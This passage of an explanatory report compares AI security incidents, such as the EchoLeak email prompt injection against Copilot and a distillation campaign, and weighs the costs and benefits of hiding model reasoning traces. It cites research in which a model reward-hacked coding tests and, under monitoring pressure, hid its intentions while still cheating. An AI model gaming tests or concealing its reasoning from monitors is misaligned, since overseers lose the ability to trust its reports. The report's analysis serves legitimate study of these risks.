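| Response time | 27 days from first activity to disruption | About four months from report to fix | Under an hour from report to fix | About a day from news report to removal of the feature |
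| What is known about harm | About 16,000 attempts at the peak | No known victims | Unknown whether others copied the data | Strangers could find and read the conversations |
| Test that could have found the fault | Check of who may use an encrypted block | Interface test with outside content and planted markers | Infrastructure scan | Usability test |

The response times are a poor guide to the companies' competence, because some fixes were harder than others. DeepSeek only had to close a database, and OpenAI only had to remove an option that few people depended on. Microsoft had to change how Copilot handled outside content without breaking its ability to summarise email. The response time for the campaign also starts from the first suspicious request, which OpenAI may have recognised only later.

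### What a case report can establish

A single well-documented case proves that a failure is possible. Aim Labs demonstrated EchoLeak, an attack using text injected in an email, on a major commercial product without the user's help. Before that, a company could have argued that such attacks were only a laboratory problem or would always need the user's help. The DeepSeek case similarly proves that a company with a very capable model can make a basic mistake with a database.

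Case reports also record how an organisation handled a problem, including how long the repair took and whether it told anyone, which laboratory experiments can't show. But the public account usually comes from the organisation itself or from whoever found the fault, and both have a reputation to protect or promote.

A single case can't show how common a failure is without knowing how many applications could have had it. EchoLeak could be the only such flaw in a hundred office assistants, or one of fifty such flaws. Willison's dozen products suggest that this type of flaw is not rare, but they are only the discovered cases, with no total to compare them to.

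Hindsight also makes it easy to overestimate how much a test would have helped. Before launch, the team behind the sharing feature would have had to choose a usability test from a long list of possible checks, most of which would have found nothing. The last row of the table is therefore more useful for planning future tests than for assigning blame.

### Which leaks become public

Open databases are unusually easy for outsiders to find. Companies such as Wiz, which sell security products, scan the internet for them and get good publicity from a discovery at a famous company. A leak in a chatbot's answer, however, may be visible to only one person. If the retailer's assistant read the staff note to the shopper, she might not realise it was internal. If a member of staff noticed, the retailer would probably change the system prompt without telling anyone.

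Published cases can reverse the apparent ranking of risks when some kinds of leak are found and reported more often than others. Suppose that in one year 1,000 assistants leak personal data in their answers and 20 companies leave a chatbot database open. If outsiders find and publish half of the open databases but only one in 500 of the leaking assistants, the public record will contain ten database cases and two assistant cases. A reader would conclude that open databases were five times as common as leaking assistants, when leaking assistants were 50 times as common as open databases.

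A publisher's interests can also affect which cases become public. OpenAI competes with Moonshot and argues that distillation threatens national security. Its report may be entirely accurate, but a company has more reason to publicize a campaign by a foreign rival than a leak caused by its own careless configuration.

Under coordinated disclosure, the usual practice in security research, the finder reports a flaw privately and gives the company time to fix it before publishing. This protects users but delays the public record. A count of published flaws in AI assistants in April 2025 would not have included EchoLeak, which Microsoft had known about since January. The practice also biases the record towards flaws that have a fix, because a finder may hold back a report if the company has no remedy.

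The next filter is the CVE programme, which gives publicly known vulnerabilities a standard number. EchoLeak is numbered CVE-2025-32711, but it might not have received a number a few years earlier, because software companies often saw no need to number flaws in cloud services that they could fix without their customers' help. In June 2024, Microsoft announced that it would start publishing numbers for critical flaws of this kind. An increase in recorded cases after that date could therefore reflect the new policy rather than worse software.

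The programme would not normally assign a vulnerability number to the other three cases: one company's failure to set a password, a sharing option that works as designed, and a campaign by users who break the terms of service. Someone who studied leaks only through vulnerability databases could therefore miss all three.

Under data protection law, by contrast, the duty to report a leak depends on whose information it exposed. In the European Union, a company must report a breach of personal data to a regulator if it is likely to put people at risk, whatever the technical cause. An open database of conversations would clearly qualify, but the retailer's 15% discount ceiling would not, because it is not personal data. The regulator need not publish the reports it receives, so researchers may never learn of the incidents.

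Providers share some information privately instead. OpenAI's report to the Frontier Model Forum could help other large providers look for the same campaign on their own services. A small developer outside the forum would have to wait for the public announcement, which came 64 days after OpenAI stopped the campaign.

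## What hiding the reasoning achieves and what it costs

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all withhold the raw reasoning of their commercial models. Some developers and researchers object that customers need to read it. Distillation experiments have produced conflicting results on how much protection secrecy provides.

### Why providers withhold it

Providers hide reasoning mainly to prevent distillation. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes reasoning traces as a prime target because they reflect how a model reaches its answer. It also warns that a copy may have the original's abilities without its safety measures. Anthropic makes the same argument and says that the Chinese company Zhipu copied the cyber capabilities of leading US models. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Google quickly went from showing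 Gemini's reasoning to hiding it, probably because it feared distillation.

The safety argument supports the policy that is also best for the providers' business. The argument may still be right, but this overlap is a good reason to look for evidence that hiding the reasoning hinders copying.

OpenAI adds that extracted reasoning can reveal information withheld from the final answer. A model may consider a dangerous detail while deciding how much of a question to answer and then leave it out, but a user who could read the reasoning trace would still see it.

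Hiding the trace also protects private data. In the dishwasher case, it keeps the shopper from seeing the staff note. In the tool study by Qiao and colleagues, it would hide the sensitive conclusions that appeared only in the trace. Javaheri and colleagues argue that showing summaries instead of traces does little to stop distillation, but agree that it may still keep passwords and access keys from leaking.

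### Why users want to see it

O'Shei, an AI and robotics specialist, argues that hidden reasoning should not become the default. He says users pay for the reasoning and need it to trace what an agent did. The reasoning often contains the first sign that an agent is going wrong, so hiding it can let the agent continue longer before anyone notices.

Suppose the retailer uses an agent to tidy its product database overnight. The agent decides that two dishwashers with similar names are duplicates and plans to delete one that has open orders. Someone who could read the trace might stop the agent before it deletes anything. Without the trace, the retailer may not notice the problem until after the deletion. The retailer could require a person to approve every deletion, but that person would still want to know why the agent proposed each one.

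Visible reasoning also helps people check finished work. If the assistant wrongly refuses a return, the trace might show that it counted the 45 days from the order date instead of the delivery date. A summary such as "checked the return period" would not reveal the mistake.

The billing complaint is easier to assess. Customers cannot count the tokens in a hidden trace. The traces that Panfilov and colleagues recovered were mostly about as long as the bills implied, so their work gives no sign of systematic overcharging. Customers cannot repeat the check now that the providers have blocked the method.

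O'Shei concedes that written reasoning is not always reliable. A model can leave out the real reason for an action, so a user who reads every word may still miss a problem.

### What students learn from full reasoning

Researchers test the distillation argument by training a smaller "student" model on the output of a stronger "teacher", with and without the teacher's reasoning. If the student does much worse without the reasoning, hiding it offers some protection.

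OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security work, giving some of them exact reasoning traces and others high-level summaries, then tested them on two security benchmarks. Anthropic reported a comparison on SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of the software repair test. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested nine defences against distillation on two Qwen models, using 10,000 training questions. One defence removed the working from the teacher model's responses and left only the final answers.

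| Experiment | Test | Trained with full reasoning | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, largest reasoning budget | ExploitBench | 36.0% | 26.2% |
| OpenAI, largest reasoning budget | SEC-bench Pro | 38.4% | 30.6% |
| OpenAI, small reasoning budget | ExploitBench | 13.6% | 18.0% |
| Anthropic | SWE-bench Verified | 80.4% | 71.8% |
| Jiang | MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 67.8% | 31.4% |
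| Jiang | HumanEval+ (short programs) | 91.5% | 93.9% |

Full reasoning gave OpenAI's and Anthropic's students an advantage of about 8 to 10 points over summaries, except at OpenAI's small budget, where the students trained on summaries did better. This is probably because students trained on long traces learn to write them, and so run out of room when the budget is small. A competitor could allow its model a larger budget, so the results at the largest budget are more relevant.

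These gaps do not show what share of the teacher's ability the students copied, because calculating that also requires each student's score before training. A student that started at 25% on ExploitBench would have learned almost nothing from the summaries, while one that started at 10% would have learned a great deal.

In Jiang's experiment, removing the reasoning more than halved the student's mathematics score but did not harm its coding. He suggests that code already contains the logic of the solution, so a student can learn from the code alone. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's result, but the tests differ. HumanEval+ tests the writing of short functions, while SWE-bench Verified tests repairs to large software projects. Much of the work in a repair is finding the fault, and the finished code doesn't show how it was found.

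Jiang's mathematics result may exaggerate the benefit of hiding reasoning. The same defence cut the teacher's own score from 78.4% to 12.6%, which he considers a severe harm to legitimate users. But deleting the working from a finished response should leave a correct answer correct. The fall suggests that the procedure damaged or lost many answers, in which case the student's training material was faulty as well as reduced. A commercial provider lets its model finish reasoning before hiding the trace, so its customers should not see a similar drop in accuracy.

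### What summaries and answers still give away

Summaries and answers may be more useful to someone copying a model than those comparisons suggest. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) generated synthetic reasoning from a commercial model's answers and summaries, then trained student models on it, a method they call Trace Inversion. A Llama student trained this way scored 52.4% on the same mathematics test, compared with 16.4% for one trained directly on the answers and summaries.

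The 36-point gap overstates how much the student gained. It scored 42.1% before any training, so training directly on summaries made it much worse, while training on the synthetic reasoning improved it by about 10 points. The same student did better, scoring 59.6%, when it learned from an open model whose reasoning anyone can read instead of from the commercial model. A Qwen student gained more from the commercial model, scoring 76.0% compared with 72.2% from the open one.

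Zhang and colleagues note that the open model was about as strong as the commercial one, and expect copying to be more worthwhile when the commercial model is much stronger. On a coding test, the method didn't improve the Qwen student's score and lowered the Llama student's.

Withdrawing the summaries too would have left customers with no account of the reasoning, and it would not have prevented the copying. The two students' mathematics scores fell by only 4 to 5 points when the synthetic reasoning was based on answers alone. Zhang and colleagues conclude that obscuring the reasoning reduces transparency for users without preventing others from copying the ability.

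Javaheri and colleagues reached a similar result by continuing the training. Students taught from summaries at first did worse than students taught from full traces, but the two groups performed about equally well after reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many problems and training favours the attempts that succeed. A serious competitor would probably use reinforcement learning anyway, so a test that stops before this stage can make a defence look more effective than it is.

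This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's experiment, because O'Shei reports that OpenAI's students also received a light amount of reinforcement learning. The results may differ because Javaheri and colleagues tested only mathematics, because their students had at most three billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model), or because they expanded the summaries into longer reasoning before training. If OpenAI's students learned from the summaries as written, OpenAI may have underestimated what a more determined copier could achieve.

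Hiding reasoning therefore probably slows copying on long security and software tasks, but its value for mathematics is doubtful. An experiment that gave OpenAI's student models expanded summaries and more reinforcement learning would help settle the disagreement.

### Spoiling the reasoning for copiers

A provider might try to show the reasoning in a form that people can use but student models cannot learn from. This is difficult because the outputs that make a model more useful can also make it easier to imitate (Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues, *The Distillation Game*, 2026).

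In Jiang's experiments, paraphrasing the teacher's responses barely affected the student, and the most thorough paraphrasing slightly raised the student's mathematics score. Replacing 30% of the responses with deliberate errors lowered the teacher's mathematics score by about 24% but the student's by only about 2%, so the errors would have harmed paying customers far more than someone copying the model.

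Javaheri and colleagues tested a subtler method, antidistillation sampling, which alters a teacher model's text and is intended to make a student model trained on it perform worse. At the lowest setting, it cut the teacher's performance by 10%, which the researchers consider too much for a commercial product. The student did worse at first but almost caught up after reinforcement learning.

A provider can instead restrict only the subjects it most wants to protect. Javaheri and colleagues cite Anthropic, which would not let Claude Fable 5 answer cybersecurity questions. This reportedly frustrated a rival's attempt to copy those skills. Legitimate security staff also lose the model's help with such questions, but the retailer's shoppers would not notice.

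### What protection costs legitimate customers

The new restrictions have forced some developers to change their software. On OpenAI's interface, an application that shortens old messages to save money may now lose the reasoning that followed them. This probably does little harm in most cases, because carried-over reasoning improved OpenAI's SWE-bench results only slightly, but the harm could be greater in a long session.

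Filters can also block legitimate requests. Radar Digital reports that Anthropic bills for some of the requests it blocks, so a customer may pay for a legitimate request and receive nothing.

At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, Anthropic's stated ceiling, an agent that makes 200 requests to complete one task would have an 18% chance of at least one wrongful block if the errors were independent. They probably aren't, because a teacher who asks for every step of a proof might repeatedly trigger a filter for reasoning extraction, while a shopper asking about a dishwasher is unlikely to trigger it. A single average doesn't show this difference, so Anthropic would need to report separate rates for different kinds of work.

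O'Shei's account of OpenAI's new defences gives the attackers' success rate but no false alarm rate. Without the false alarm rate, a developer cannot tell how much of the improvement came from refusing more requests of every kind.

False alarms are hard to avoid when a filter judges one request at a time. Anthropic explains in an earlier post on distillation that a single request from a campaign may look harmless, and the campaign becomes recognisable only when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Javaheri and colleagues therefore favour defences that examine related requests together. Such defences could avoid flagging a teacher who asks about one proof, but they are difficult to run in real time because attackers spread their requests over many accounts and locations.

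Hiding the reasoning also limits what researchers can study. According to Interconnects, prominent early research on reasoning built on Gemini's traces when they were still visible. Researchers can still study open models, but their findings may not apply to the strongest commercial models.

### Hidden from users or missing from the trace

A provider that hides a model's reasoning trace from customers can still read it for signs of misbehaviour. That safeguard weakens if the provider also trains the model to keep unwanted content out of its reasoning.

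In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a reasoning model on programming tasks, where it learned to take shortcuts, such as making the tests pass without writing working code. A second model checked the reasoning for signs of cheating. When the researchers penalised the reasoning it flagged, the first model learned to hide its intentions but still took shortcuts at a significant rate.

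Someone who looked only at the traces would have thought the model's behaviour had improved more than it had. A model can avoid a penalty on its reasoning by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less, and training rewards both. The researchers therefore advise against putting strong training pressure directly on a model's reasoning.

Filtering what users see creates no such incentive, as long as the filter's results aren't used in training. The filter runs after the model has written its reasoning, and the provider still has the unfiltered text.

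| | Filtering what users see | Penalising the reasoning in training |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on what the model writes | None | The model learns to leave out what the penalty targets |
| What the user can read | A summary or nothing | Whatever the provider shows of the altered trace |
| What the provider can monitor | The full trace | A trace that may omit the behaviour of interest |
| How to reverse it | Change the filter | Retrain the model or return to an earlier version |

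Suppose the retailer's provider penalised the assistant in training whenever its trace mentioned a staff note. The assistant might learn to ignore such notes, or it might keep refusing refunds because of them but stop writing down the reason. A filter would also hide any mention of the note from the shopper, but an auditor with access to the full trace could find out why she was refused.

This raises a concern about the privacy training described earlier, in which Das and colleagues taught models to leave personal details out of their reasoning. Replacing a phone number with a placeholder is much less worrying than concealing a shortcut, and those models learned from examples rather than from being penalized. Still, developers who use such training should check that the model continues to mention its mistakes and shortcuts.

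OpenAI's training against extraction attempts is a less direct case. Developers can teach a model not to repeat its reasoning in an answer without penalizing the reasoning itself. But the same model writes both, so OpenAI would have to measure whether the model also starts withholding information from its reasoning.

Filtering lets the provider keep monitoring the reasoning, but O'Shei's objection concerns the customer's ability to do so. A provider may notice that an agent is trying to cheat on a test, but it can't know that one of the retailer's two similar dishwashers has open orders. The provider could let customers write their own rules for an automated monitor, which would read the full trace and return only an alert. The retailer could then pause the agent before the deletion without seeing the reasoning. The retailer would have to trust the monitor, and it should still check the agent's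 actions, because the reasoning may not include everything the agent does.
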